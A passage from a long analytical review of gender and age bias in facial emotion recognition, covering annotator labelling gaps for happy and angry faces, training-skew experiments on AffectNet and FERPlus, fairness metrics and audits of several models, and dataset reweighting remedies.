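
Even the AffectNet and ExpW results depend on the scale used to measure the gap. A rate near 60% has more room to rise than one near 80%, so it helps to compare odds, the number of "happy" labels divided by the number of other labels. In AffectNet, a woman's odds of being labeled "happy" are 1.70 times a man's for a partial smile and 1.75 times for a full smile, so the gap is slightly narrower for partial smiles. In ExpW, the gap is slightly wider for partial smiles, with a ratio of 1.70 compared with 1.66 for full smiles. In RAF-DB, it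 is much narrower for partial smiles, with a ratio of 1.4 compared with 2.3.

*Identification of Emotional Facial Expressions*, a study of expression, intensity and eye gaze, varied intensity directly and also found mixed results. The difference in accuracy between male and female faces changed with intensity for happiness and disgust, but not significantly for anger. So there is no good reason to assume that gender bias is always worst for subtle expressions.

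### Other explanations for the happiness gap

Chen and Joo tested OpenFace on 24,600 EmotioNet images that experienced annotators had coded for action units. OpenFace's accuracy for AU12 was 88.7% on men and 88.5% on women. They concluded that the detector's errors were random with respect to gender, so any remaining difference had to come from the labels.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because two detectors can have the same accuracy and make different kinds of error. The F1 score, which ignores correctly identified absences, was 0.830 for men and 0.866 for women:

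F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. Combined with the accuracies, these scores imply that correctly detected smiles made up about 28% of the men's images and 37% of the women's. If false alarms and misses were equally common, 83% of the men's detected smiles were real, compared with 87% of the women's.

An annotator with no gender bias could then produce a gap. If this annotator labeled 85% of real smiles as happy, along with 10% of the faces that OpenFace mistook for smiles, the rates of happy labels would be 72% for men and 75% for women. The actual gap in AffectNet for all faces with detected AU12 was 8 points, so such errors could explain perhaps a third of it.

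Intensity is a second problem, because "present" covers both a faint smile and a broad one. Fan, Lam and Li (2021), in *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression*, used their own software to measure smiles in 4,800 Flickr photographs labelled "happy", with equal numbers for each combination of gender, age and race. Women's AU12 was stronger by 0.165 standard deviations, and AU6 did not differ significantly. A lower threshold for labelling women happy would have made their smiles weaker on average, so this looks like a real difference in movement. It also fits a large meta-analysis in which women smiled more and studies in which they exaggerated positive expressions, all cited in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*.

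The difference is small, but it could matter. If the label depended only on the strength of AU12, a shift of 0.165 standard deviations would raise AffectNet's rate for men's partial smiles from 60.8% to about 67%, compared with women's actual rate of 72.5%. Chen and Joo repeated their analysis with intensity scores, and gender still predicted the label in every internet dataset. However, they plot the curves without giving a coefficient, and the scores also contain detector errors.

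Chen and Joo attribute the smaller gaps in the laboratory datasets to careful checking by experts. But in KDEF and the Chicago database, the label is the expression the photographer asked for, so there was little opportunity for this kind of bias whether or not experts checked the labels.

These databases are also small. The partial-smile gap in the Chicago database was 10.4 points, nearly as large as AffectNet's, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a comparison of roughly 130 photographs, and a sample that size would detect a true gap as large as AffectNet's only about a quarter of the time. If the 10.4-point gap is real, annotators can't have caused it. Men and women may have posed differently, or OpenFace may have measured their faces differently.

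Annotation bias remains a likely part of the happiness gap in the internet datasets, but Chen and Joo's figures probably overstate its size.

### Anger

The gender differences look larger for anger. Among people with lowered brows (AU4), annotators labelled 28.7% of men and 11.2% of women "angry" in AffectNet, and 29.5% and 6.1% in RAF-DB. In ExpW the figures were 14.5% and 12.6%, and the difference was not significant.

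Textbook anger combines lowered brows with raised upper eyelids (AU5), tightened eyelids (AU7) and tightened lips (AU23). These four movements have 16 possible combinations, too many for the available images, so Chen and Joo controlled for one movement at a time. For three of them, the label "angry" was almost as common in AffectNet without the movement as with it. For example, men had the label 8.8% of the time without AU7 and 9.3% with it, and women 3.7% and 3.9%. A movement that makes so little difference to the label can't explain why men get it more often, so controlling for it leaves the gender gap mostly unchanged.

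AU4 (lowered brows) does change the label, but OpenFace detected it less accurately on men (85.4%) than on women (92.8%). Chen and Joo equalised accuracy at about 85.6% by choosing separate thresholds for men and women, which doubled the error rate for women. If lowered brows were uncommon in women's images, as seems likely, most of the new errors were false positives. Many women in the "lowered brows" group would then have had no lowered brows, and annotators would have been right not to call them angry. EmotioNet has no codes for AU7 or AU23, so those two had no accuracy check.

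Chen and Joo found no comparable gender gap for other expressions. Surprise, fear and disgust made up only about 4%, 1% and 1% of their AffectNet images, so a gap would have been hard to find.

### Age

For age, Chen and Joo compared only happiness. These are the shares of faces labelled "happy" when OpenFace detected raised lip corners without raised cheeks:

| Dataset | Up to 19 (%) | 20–39 (%) | 40–59 (%) | 60 and over (%) |
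| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AffectNet, manual labels | 74.6 | 69.7 | 59.9 | 52.5 |
| ExpW | 76.3 | 70.8 | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| RAF-DB (last two bands are 40–69 and 70 and over) | 85.9 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 74.1 |

They conclude that annotators are generally more likely to call younger people happy. AffectNet and ExpW support this, but RAF-DB doesn't. In RAF-DB, the age differences for partial smiles are not significant, and annotators labeled people with full smiles happy more often at ages 40 to 69 (90.3%) than at 20 to 39 (85.7%).

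The paper's summary of RAF-DB in two age groups appears to show the opposite, with 90.3% for people under 40 and 85.7% for those over 40. The under-40 figure can't be right, because the two younger bands have rates of 83.7% and 85.7%, and their combined rate has to lie between those. The columns were probably switched. Chen and Joo also report no test of whether OpenFace works equally well at different ages, which matters because a wrinkle beside the eye can resemble a raised cheek.

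### Angry men and happy women

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties by putting identical expressions on different faces. Chen and Joo took their hypothesis partly from *The Confounded Nature of Angry Men and Happy Women* (Becker, Kenrick and colleagues, 2007), which reports seven studies of students. In the first study, 75% of the students who imagined an angry face pictured a man, compared with 39% of those who imagined a happy face.

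In the second study, 38 students sorted photographs of six men and six women as angry or happy. They were faster and more accurate with anger on men's faces and with happiness on women's. The men and women photographed might have posed the emotions differently, so another study used computer-generated faces with expression changes of identical size. The pattern was the same. However, the paper reports using data from 21 people in this analysis, while its test statistics imply 31.

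The study closest to annotation tested 49 students with angry, happy, fearful and neutral faces, each shown for between 14 and 67 milliseconds. The students called neutral male faces angry 19.3% of the time and neutral female faces 12.1%. They called neutral female faces happy more often than neutral male faces (13.6% against 11.0%), but that difference was not significant. They recognised happiness more accurately on women than on men (75.1% against 62.5%) and anger about equally well on both. Annotators can look for much longer, so their error rates are probably lower.

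Hama and Koeda (2023), in *Characteristics of healthy Japanese young adults with respect to recognition of facial expressions*, applied the same animated movements to two male and two female Japanese faces. Thirty students judged 1,224 clips. They recognised anger better on the male faces, and happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise better on the female ones, so the gap doesn't simply depend on whether an emotion is positive or negative. They also rated the same happy movements as more intense on the female faces. This is good evidence that a gender gap can arise without any difference in movement, but with only two faces of each gender, the individual faces may have contributed to it.

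Later results are less uniform. *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces* repeated Becker's sorting task and found the same pattern in errors, but the difference in speed between happy men and happy women was not significant. *Interference among the Processing of Facial Emotion, Face Race, and Face Gender* cites one study that found no interaction between gender and emotion. It also cites evidence that the result depends on the number of faces used. With about 32 faces, gender and emotion each affected judgements of the other, but with about four, the influence went only one way.

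The influence of emotion on gender judgements is also a problem for audits. In Becker's third study, 32 students judged the gender of the same faces, and were faster to identify the gender of happy women and angry men. A gender classifier may have a similar bias. If it labels some cheerful men as women and some stern women as men, it will create or exaggerate a link between gender and emotion. Chen and Joo's classifier was 94.5% accurate, so its errors could have produced a small effect of this kind in AffectNet and ExpW.

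### Stereotypes or the shape of the face?

Becker and colleagues doubted that stereotypes were the whole explanation. Men tend to have heavier brows, thinner lips and more angular jaws, and anger lowers the brows and compresses the mouth. A man's face at rest may therefore look slightly angry.

Researchers altered computer-generated faces to test whether looking masculine makes a face look angrier. In one study, viewers compared a more masculine and a more feminine version of nine neutral or mildly expressive faces. Most viewers chose the masculine version as angrier in all nine pairs, although the feminine version had the angrier or less happy expression in five of them. In another study, a lower brow ridge made androgynous faces look both more masculine and angrier. Men's clothing made the faces look more masculine but not angrier, and women's clothing made them look slightly angrier, if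 anything.

The clothing result counts against a simple stereotype, but participants were told to judge only the face. People who think of a face as male because of a shirt also may not apply the same expectations as when they see a man. The jaw results fit the theory poorly too, because a more angular jaw made faces look angrier without making them look more masculine.

*Stereotypes and Structure in the Interaction between Facial Emotional Expression and Sex Characteristics* (Craig and Lee, 2020) reviewed the research and concluded that facial structure and stereotypes can both affect how people recognise emotions on men's and women's faces. Some experiments found that people recognised happiness faster than sadness on women's faces but not on men's. Facial structure explains this poorly, because sadness has no obvious connection with a masculine face. A generally more positive view of women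 explains it better.

Under Chen and Joo's definition, both causes produce annotation bias, since the label differs although the movement is the same. They differ in practice because telling annotators about stereotypes might reduce the effect of expectations but wouldn't change how a heavy brow looks. Software could also mistake a heavy brow for a lowered one. OpenFace's original error rate for lowered brows was twice as high on men as on women, as one would expect if it sometimes made this mistake, though the published accuracies don't separate false alarms from misses.

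### Wrinkles read as expressions

Ageing changes the resting face more than gender does. In *Through a glass darkly*, a study of wrinkles and emotion, viewers rated neutral old faces as more expressive than neutral young ones, and saw more anger and happiness in them. They saw more contempt, disgust and surprise in old women and more sadness in old men, while ratings of fear did not differ.

*What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* describes an experiment that applied identical expressions to computer-generated young and old faces, to exclude any difference in how young and old people move their faces. Viewers saw the intended emotion as more intense on the young faces and saw more unintended emotions on the old ones. On neutral old faces, they saw anger and fear in particular. The same article cites an older study of 14 elderly models, in which more than 60% of the labels for neutral faces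 were negative. Viewers in that study apparently couldn't answer "neutral", and lists of basic emotions are mostly negative, which makes the figure less striking.

*Facial age affects emotional expression decoding*, a review, reports that listeners recognised emotion equally well in older and younger voices. This suggests that the difficulty in recognising older people's emotions lies in the face.

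But wrinkles may not be the main reason older people's expressions are harder to read. *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals* compared natural photographs with digitally aged and rejuvenated ones. The odds of a correct answer were 16.2% lower for artificially aged faces than for young ones, and 50.9% lower for naturally old faces. They were 74.8% lower for rejuvenated old faces, even though the signs of age had been removed. If viewers were right about 80% of young faces, these odds would mean about 77% for artificially aged faces, 66% for naturally old faces and 50% for rejuvenated ones.

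The study's explanation is that older people have more difficulty producing clear expressions with their facial muscles. Digital editing could also have blurred or distorted the expression, which might be why the rejuvenated faces had the worst results. A label has annotation bias if wrinkles make the same movement look angrier, but if the movement is weaker, the annotator may be describing the face correctly, and the face is hard to label because its expression is subtle.

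Among faces labelled "happy", Fan and colleagues found stronger AU6 (cheek raising) in people aged 40 to 69 than in those aged 20 to 39. Older people may have needed a bigger smile to get that label, but the software could also have mistaken wrinkles around their eyes for raised cheeks.

### Who the annotators are

Women are somewhat better than men at identifying the intended emotion. *Sex differences in facial emotion recognition across varying expression intensity levels* found that women had a medium-sized advantage on videos of ten expressions, including neutral, at every intensity. In Hama and Koeda's experiment, women were more accurate with sadness, fear, disgust and surprise, but not with happiness or anger. They also rated happy, sad, disgusted and surprised expressions as more intense than men did.

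An annotation team with equal numbers of women and men wouldn't necessarily remove gender bias, though. In Becker's experiment with brief exposures, male and female students showed a similar link between gender and emotion, and Hama and Koeda also found no significant difference between male and female raters in the overall pattern. However, *What's in a Face* found that men rated women's neutral faces as happier than women did.

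Annotators' age affects accuracy more clearly. *The Effects of Separate Facial Areas on Emotion Recognition* cites two meta-analyses in which older adults had particular difficulty recognizing anger, fear and sadness. The more recent one found large differences only with still images, the kind most facial emotion datasets contain. The paper also cites a study in which people aged 40 to 59 did worse than those aged 18 to 39, so the change may begin well before old age.

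It is unclear whether older annotators would label older faces better, because the evidence that people read emotions best in their own age group is mixed. *Emotion Processing in Late Adulthood* cites some studies that found an own-age advantage and others in which everyone read younger faces better. It says few studies have tested this because most sets of test photographs show young adults. *Adolescent Basic Facial Emotion Recognition Is Not Influenced by Puberty or Own-Age Bias* found that adolescents were no faster or more accurate when judging other adolescents, and cites similar results for children aged 7 and 10 and for younger and older adults. People do seem to remember faces of their own age better, but remembering a face is a different task from reading its emotion.

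Few datasets report the annotator information needed to study these biases. Of the 130 that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, only 18 reported their annotators' gender and nine gave an age range. Not all of the datasets used outside annotators, but at least 54 did, so at most a third of those reported gender. In the datasets that gave these details, the gender balance was close to even and young adults were the most common age group. The age ranges ran from about 21 to 57 on average.

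These totals don't show who labelled which face. AffectNet had only a dozen annotators and one label for most images, so a few people with strong labelling habits could have produced much of its gender gap. Testing that would require an anonymous annotator ID for each label, plus the annotator's gender and age.

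## How skewed data and biased labels change predictions

A model can learn the link between gender and expression from its training images, and it can learn annotators' habits from the labels. Ordinary datasets contain both, so a gender gap in a model's predictions isn't enough to identify the cause. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one feature of the training data and keep the test faces the same.

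### Removing women from every class, or from one

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues drew training sets of about 117,000 images each from AffectNet. They kept the number of faces under each emotion label fixed and varied only the share of women, using gender labels from FairFace. They trained a standard network (ResNet50) on each set and measured its recall on AffectNet's test faces, which is the share of faces with a given label that the model labels correctly. If the model calls 170 of 200 happy women happy, its recall for happy women is 0.85.

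Training a network only on men's expressions harmed its recall for women surprisingly little. Recall for angry women differed most, at about 20 points lower than after training only on women. For the other expressions, the difference was at most about 10 points.

The team then removed women from the happy class alone, and recall for happy women fell from above 0.85 to below 0.4. The happy class was identical in the two experiments, with 54,241 men and no women. The only difference was that the second training set had women in the other six classes, which made the model much worse at recognising happy women.

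Very few happy women were needed to prevent this. Once they made up roughly 10% of the class, recall was back above 0.85.

### Gender as a clue

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. A classifier that uses gender as a clue estimates

odds of "happy" = (evidence in the face) × (happy faces ÷ other faces of that gender in training).

The evidence is how many times more likely the visible features are on a happy face than on any other face. The second factor is the ratio of happy faces to other faces within each gender. If women make up 10% of every class, this ratio is 0.86 for both women and men, so gender doesn't help predict whether a face is happy. If women make up 10% of the happy class and half of every other class, the ratio is 5,424/31,565 = 0.17 for women and 48,817/31,565 = 1.55 for men.

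| Evidence in the face | Probability of "happy" for a woman | Probability of "happy" for a man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faint smile (3 times likelier on a happy face) | 34% | 82% |
| Clear smile (50 times likelier) | 90% | 99% |

Although this calculation uses made-up strengths of evidence and a neural network doesn't carry it out exactly, it fits the results quite well. Most happy faces in AffectNet are easy to recognise, so a clear smile outweighs the misleading clue. If the training data contains no happy women, the second factor is zero, and a model that never calls a woman happy makes no mistakes in training.

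The original AffectNet contains a weaker version of the same clue. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) gives its full counts by gender and label. There are 1.26 happy faces for every face with another label among women, and 0.63 among men. The same ratio for anger is 0.05 among women and 0.15 among men, so a classifier that made full use of gender would need almost three times as much evidence to call a woman angry as to call a man angry.

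### Skewing two classes at once

Internet datasets tend to have too few angry women and too many happy ones, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also skewed the gender balance of both classes in opposite directions. The results for happiness were much as before, with the worst losses at the extremes, but anger was more sensitive to the skew. Recall for angry faces was about 0.4 for both genders in the balanced set, rose to about 0.6 for a gender that supplied all the angry faces, and fell to about 0.1 for a gender that supplied none. The change was roughly steady across the range, as one would expect if the evidence for anger is usually weak.

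When happiness and anger were skewed in the same direction, so that women were missing from both classes, the model also began to over-predict the remaining labels for women. Recall for those labels rose by up to 0.2. The higher recall for neutral women, for example, is misleading on its own because the extra "neutral" predictions include happy and angry women whom the model mislabelled.

The 2024 follow-up extended the test to every expression, using 88 training sets in all. The gaps here are women's recall minus men's, in percentage points:

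| Class with altered gender shares | No women in the class | Only women in the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | −44 | +47 |
| Neutral | −69 | +76 |
| Happiness | About −60 | About +60 |
| Disgust, fear, sadness, surprise | −20 to −50 | +20 to +50 |

Most of each gap came from the under-represented gender's losses. In the anger experiment, that gender lost up to 40 points, while the over-represented gender gained less than 10. The gaps were widest for neutral and happiness, probably because these are the two largest classes, which makes gender a more useful clue.

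When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues changed the share of women equally in all classes, the average gender gap ranged only from −6 to +7 points. Training only on men left angry women 24 points behind angry men, but training only on women left angry men almost unaffected. The researchers suggest that women and men may express anger differently. Annotation bias is another possible explanation for the asymmetry, because annotators may have required different facial movements before labelling a woman "angry".

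### Is a little skew harmless?

An earlier experiment by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggested that it might be. They trained a simpler network (VGG11) ten times on each version of the FERPlus data, using training sets of about 9,500 images.

| Training set | Recall, angry men (%) | Recall, angry women (%) | Recall, happy men (%) | Recall, happy women (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 76.3 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
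| No angry women | 81.3 | 51.9 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
| No angry men | 55.9 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| No happy women | 74.4 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 78.0 |
| No happy men | 74.2 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 87.9 |

The widest gap between men and women was 29 percentage points, for anger when the training data included no angry women. Disgust also showed large gaps, even when its training data had not been deliberately skewed. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 16 disgusted men and 15 disgusted women, so those gaps mean very little.

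Removing images of happy women caused a drop of only about 10 points here, compared with more than 45 on AffectNet. A 48-pixel grey image may not show gender clearly enough for the network to use it as a clue. The networks and training set sizes also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

With milder skew, the gaps stayed close to those of the balanced set, and the team described a "safe zone". Converted into shares, the zone is about 44% to 56% women for anger and 37.5% to 62.5% for happiness. FERPlus's own happy class (61.3% women) falls just inside the zone, while its angry class (36.3%) falls outside it.

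I would not rely on those limits, and neither would the follow-up: on AffectNet, small amounts of skew already changed the predictions.

These limits are also doubtful because the gap in the balanced set varied by about 5 points from one training run to the next, so a shift of two or three points could go undetected even in an average of ten runs. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues think the larger training set made the AffectNet models more sensitive, which is also possible.

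The AffectNet results allow a rough estimate of the effect of the dataset's actual skew. Women make up 28% of its angry faces. Linear interpolation between the two extremes for anger gives a gap of about 18 points against women at that share. The happy class is 60% women, which is within the range where recall barely changes.

### Changing the labels

Chen and Joo tried to isolate annotation bias by training one model on ExpW's original labels and another on corrected ones. For each combination of raised cheeks and raised lip corners, they relabeled randomly chosen men as "happy" and some women as "not happy" until the "happy" label was equally common in both genders. They tested both models on posed faces from the Chicago Face Database, balanced so that 36.3% of each gender was happy.

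The first model classified 39.2% of women and 33.4% of men as happy, a gap of 5.7 points. The second classified 36.6% of women and 36.0% of men as happy, a gap of 0.5 points.

This is good evidence that something in ExpW biases a model towards "happy" for women, but it doesn't prove that the labels alone are responsible. The second model was also trained on a different mix of images, with exactly 3,000 for each combination of gender and the two movements. That removes the excess of smiling women along with the label bias. Training a model on the same balanced images with their original labels would separate the two effects.

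The size of the drop is uncertain too. When Chen and Joo later trained five models on random samples of 20,000 original ExpW images, the average gap was 5.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a single comparison before and after relabelling could easily be off by several points. They had also removed the easiest test faces, which probably made the gap wider than it would be on the full database.

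AffectNet provides a second example of labels passing into predictions. Its makers trained a network on the manual labels and used it to label about 540,000 further images. Chen and Joo compared how often women and men with the same detected movements had the label "happy":

| Detected movement | Manual labels: men / women (%) | Automatic labels: men / women (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 8.6 / 12.5 | 15.1 / 23.6 |
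| Lip corners only | 60.8 / 72.5 | 81.1 / 87.3 |
| Both | 77.8 / 86.0 | 90.7 / 93.4 |

The network's labels favour women in every row, as the annotators' labels do. The gap is wider for faces without a detected smile than for faces with one. The odds ratio in favour of women is 1.5 to 1.7 in the automatic labels and 1.5 to 1.8 in the manual ones, so the network seems to have reproduced the gap without clearly enlarging it. The two sets contain different images, and errors in detecting smiles affect both.

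Editing a face is a more direct test because the person and the expression stay the same. In an experiment cited by Chen and Joo, Emily Denton and colleagues tested a smile classifier trained on celebrity photographs. The classifier became more likely to classify a face as smiling when editing software removed a beard or added lipstick. Beards and lipstick also change how clearly the mouth stands out, so gender may not be the whole explanation.

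### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Audits of finished models use several definitions of fairness, which can disagree. Suppose an anger detector examines 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Angry faces | Angry faces detected | Other faces | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 50 | 20 | 950 | 10 |
| Men | 130 | 78 | 870 | 52 |

Equal opportunity requires the same recall for each group. The detector finds 40% of the angry women and 60% of the angry men, so it misses this standard by 20 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal recall and equal false alarm rates. The detector's false alarm rate is about 1% for women and 6% for men, so it fails both requirements.

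Demographic parity requires the detector to classify the same share of each group as angry, regardless of the labels. Here it classifies 3% of women and 13% of men as angry. A perfect detector would still fail, because 5% of these women and 13% of these men are angry. Treatment equality compares the ratio of misses to false alarms, which is 3 for women and 1 for men.

All of these measures except demographic parity treat the test labels as correct. If annotators failed to label some angry women as "angry", a model that made the same mistakes would score perfectly on equal opportunity. Chen and Joo avoid that problem by testing on posed faces, but most audits test a model on the same kind of labels it was trained on.

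### An audit of seven models

Hosseini and colleagues trained seven models on the combined training images of AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB, then measured all four kinds of fairness on 22,858 validation images. MobileNet, ResNet and XceptionNet are convolutional networks, which analyse small patches of an image and combine the results. ViT is a transformer, which compares patches across the whole image. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, and POSTER and CEPrompt are specialised for facial expressions.

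For each measure, the team took the expression with the largest gap, then averaged the four results into one score. The last two columns show the differences in recall between women and men:

| Model | Age score | Gender score | Recall gap, happiness (points) | Recall gap, anger (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet | 6.5 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 4.6 |
| ResNet | 9.2 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| XceptionNet | 9.0 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
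| ViT | 9.8 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| CLIP | 11.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| POSTER | 7.8 | 17.0 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| CEPrompt | 7.6 | 14.6 | 6.8 | 11.6 |

The recall gaps are absolute values, so they don't show which gender did worse. The controlled experiments suggest that these models miss angry women and happy men more often. The anger gaps of 5 to 15 points are somewhat smaller than the 18 points estimated from AffectNet's skew.

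High average accuracy did not guarantee a small gender gap. POSTER had the highest average across expressions (62.4%), but its recall for anger differed by 11.6 points between the genders.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that ViT and CLIP are the most biased models and ResNet and XceptionNet the least. For gender, that ranking depends heavily on treatment equality, where ViT scored 34.8 and ResNet 16.0. This measure is a ratio of two kinds of error, so it can change a lot when either kind is rare. Averaging only the other three measures gives all seven models gender scores between 11.7 and 13.8, a range too narrow to support strong claims about architecture.

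The demographic parity scores show a gap of 14 to 16 points between women and men in how often the models predict happiness. The labels in the merged datasets have a gap of 18 points, with 53% of women and 35% of men labelled "happy", based on DeepFace's gender labels. If the validation images have a similar mix, the models are reproducing a difference in the labels and not adding to it.

The equalized odds scores are hard to interpret. For anger, ViT has a gender gap of 11.0 points in recall but an equalized odds score of only 4.8. The score would be at least 11.0 if it were the larger of the gaps in recall and false alarms, and at least 5.5 if it were their simple average. It may be a weighted average dominated by the many faces that aren't angry, in which case it can be low even when the model recognises anger much more often in one gender than the other.

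### Was age bias really the lowest?

Every model in the audit had a lower score for age than for gender, which Hosseini and colleagues interpreted as relatively fair performance across age groups. The test was unlikely to show anything else, because the validation set probably included too few children and older people. If its age mix matched DeepFace's estimate for the merged datasets, it contained about 70 children up to age 15 and 230 people over 54, spread over seven expressions.

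The team also required at least 1,000 samples per group. The full merged collection meets this minimum, but a validation set with the same mix would not. So the age scores either depend on very few faces or mainly compare people aged 16 to 32 with people aged 33 to 53.

DeepFace's age estimates are a bigger problem. In *Bridging the Gap*, Hu, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2024) had two people label the apparent age and gender of about 20,000 AffectNet images, then trained a model on those labels to label the rest. They count 33,212 children under ten in the original training set. Those children alone would make up almost 8% of Hosseini's merged collection, but DeepFace classified only 0.3% of that collection as aged up to 15. It must have put most of the children in the adult groups.

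Such errors hide differences in accuracy between age groups. Suppose a model recognises 75% of adults' expressions and 55% of children's, and children make up a tenth of the faces that DeepFace puts in the group aged 16 to 32. Recall for that group would be 73%, only 2 points below recall for adults, even though recall for children is 20 points below it.

Hu's labels put women at 50% of AffectNet's images, which largely settles the earlier question about its gender balance. DeepFace's large male majority was probably an error, which would also make the audit understate gender gaps. If DeepFace labels a quarter of women as men, about a fifth of the people it labels as men are women, and a difference in recall would shrink by about a fifth.

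### Audits with more young and old faces

Hu and colleagues redivided six facial datasets so that the training, validation and test sets had similar mixes of labels, ages and genders. AffectNet's test set grew from 3,999 images to 87,710, and its number of faces aged 70 or over rose from 27 to 1,061. They compared each model's overall F1 score with its average F1 across demographic groups. A group average below the overall score suggests that the model does worse on smaller groups.

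On RAF-DB, all 22 models had an average score across five age groups that was 3 to 11 points lower than their overall score. Their average across genders was never more than 3 points lower. ResNet18, for example, scored 65.7 overall, 57.5 across age groups and 64.8 across genders. This pattern is the reverse of Hosseini's finding.

Some of the shortfall for age may come from using F1, which tends to fall when an expression is rare in a group, and RAF-DB's new test set has only 167 people aged 70 or over. On AffectNet with seven expressions, where the groups are much larger, the two averages were close to each other and to the overall score.

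Their second measure, statistical parity, compares how often a model predicts each expression for different groups. For gender, all 22 models scored 1.0 or less out of 100 on AffectNet with seven expressions, and Hu and colleagues call this version of the dataset inherently fair. That is hard to believe because, by FairFace's count, "happy" labels are 17 points more common among women than men in AffectNet, so a reasonably accurate model should predict happiness more often for women. When contempt is added as an eighth category, the reported gender scores rise to between 16 and 19, although contempt makes up less than 2% of the test images. A difference in how the scores were calculated seems more likely than a loss of fairness.

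Action unit detection also varied more by age than by gender. On EmotioNet, the largest difference between age groups in how often a model detected a movement averaged 12 to 17 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for gender. But there are nine age groups and only two genders, and the difference between the highest and lowest values tends to be larger with more groups, even when the model is unbiased. Real differences in how often people of different ages smile would also widen the age gap.

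### Valence and arousal

Categories aren't the only predictions that can differ between groups. Hu and colleagues tested 15 models on AffectNet's valence and arousal scores, using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) between predictions and annotators' scores. These are five of the 15, with valence and arousal averaged:

| Model | All test faces | Average across age groups | Average across genders |
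| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUXI | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.710 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| VGG16 | 0.709 | 0.697 | 0.704 |
| ResNet18 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.693 |

The age average was the lowest figure for all 15 models. It was about 0.014 below the overall score on average, twice the shortfall for gender. These differences are small, but an average over nine age groups could hide a large one. If eight groups matched the overall score, the ninth group's CCC would have to be about 0.12 lower to produce this shortfall. Hu and colleagues don't report the groups separately, so we can't tell whether the models do much worse on one group or slightly worse on several.

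A small shortfall can also arise without any bias. Women in AffectNet have more happy labels, so their valence scores are probably higher on average. Predicting that difference between women and men raises a model's overall CCC. It doesn't raise the CCC computed within each gender, so that score is a little lower even if the model is equally good for both.

The experiments on happy and angry faces have no counterpart for valence and arousal, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left out because continuous scores would need a different definition of stereotypical skew. A model could learn to give women higher valence scores than men for the same faint smile, and this might barely change the CCC.

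### Commercial and general-purpose models

Outside researchers usually can't retrain a commercial system on altered data, so they test it on people whose age or gender they know. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite two such audits. Kim and colleagues (2021) tested commercial systems on an age-labeled dataset of young, middle-aged and older adults, and Ahmad and colleagues (2022) tested them on videos of politicians, comparing results by age, gender and other characteristics.

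Dominguez-Catena and colleagues treat the study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that representational skew can matter for age even though it mostly doesn't for gender. This is plausible because wrinkles can look like expressions, so a model trained on young adults may have more trouble with old faces than a model trained on men has with women's faces. But an outside audit can't separate the effect of having too few old faces in the training data from the effect of old faces being harder to read, as they are for human viewers too.

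CLIP, the closest to a general-purpose model in Hosseini's audit, mostly repeated the older pattern, even though it learned from far more varied images than any emotion dataset contains. It had the largest gender gap in recall for anger and was the least accurate model, recognising 9.4% of disgusted faces and 25.8% of fearful ones.

However, the team fine-tuned CLIP's final classification stage on the same skewed datasets as the other models, so its gaps may come from that stage and not from its original training. CLIP's results also can't show whether chat models, which can describe a person's emotion without training on emotion labels, repeat, reduce or change the gaps by gender and age. Testing chat models on posed faces with known ages, with and without examples from an emotion dataset, would help separate the effects of their general training from those of the labels.

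## Correcting the data, the labels and the tests

Collecting more old faces doesn't change how annotators read them, and better labels don't add anyone to a dataset. Most remedies act on one fault and leave the others alone:

| Fault | Remedies that act on it | What they leave in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few children and old people | Targeted collection, synthetic faces, reweighting by age | Bias in the labels |
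| An expression tied to one gender | Resampling or reweighting within each expression | Bias in the labels |
| Different labels for the same movement | Relabelling, or training guided by action units | Errors of the action unit detector |
| Split votes | Soft labels, models of individual annotators | Biases that most annotators share |
| Biased test labels | Test faces with posed expressions or expert codes | The gap between posed and everyday faces |

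### Balancing the faces

Equalizing the total numbers of women and men in a dataset is the easiest correction, but it can leave individual expressions skewed. Hu and colleagues count 144,422 women and 142,172 men in AffectNet's original training set. Removing 2,250 women would make the totals equal, but women would still make up only about 28% of the angry faces. Correcting that stereotypical skew requires balancing the genders within each expression.

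Resampling can balance a dataset by gender by discarding images. AffectNet has about 6,962 images of angry women and 54,241 of happy men, according to FairFace's gender labels. To get equal numbers of women and men within each class, a developer would have to discard 44% of the angry faces and 19% of the happy ones.

Reweighting keeps every image but makes some count for more in the loss. Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, give each training face the weight

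*w* = *N*ₘᵢₙ / *N*ₛₐ,

where *N*ₛₐ is the number of faces with expression *s* in age group *a*, and *N*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smallest such group.

The same formula works for gender. The invented dataset has 350 happy and 150 angry women, and 150 happy and 350 angry men. Weighting by gender alone changes nothing, because each gender already has 500 faces. Weighting by gender and expression together gives happy women and angry men a weight of 150/350 = 0.43 and everyone else a weight of 1. Each of the four groups then counts as 150 faces, and Cramér's V drops from 0.4 to 0.

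Reweighting can't add variety, though, because a dataset with a hundred angry old women still has only those hundred people, however heavily each is weighted. It also doesn't change the labels, so if annotators labeled some angry women "neutral", those women stay in the neutral class.

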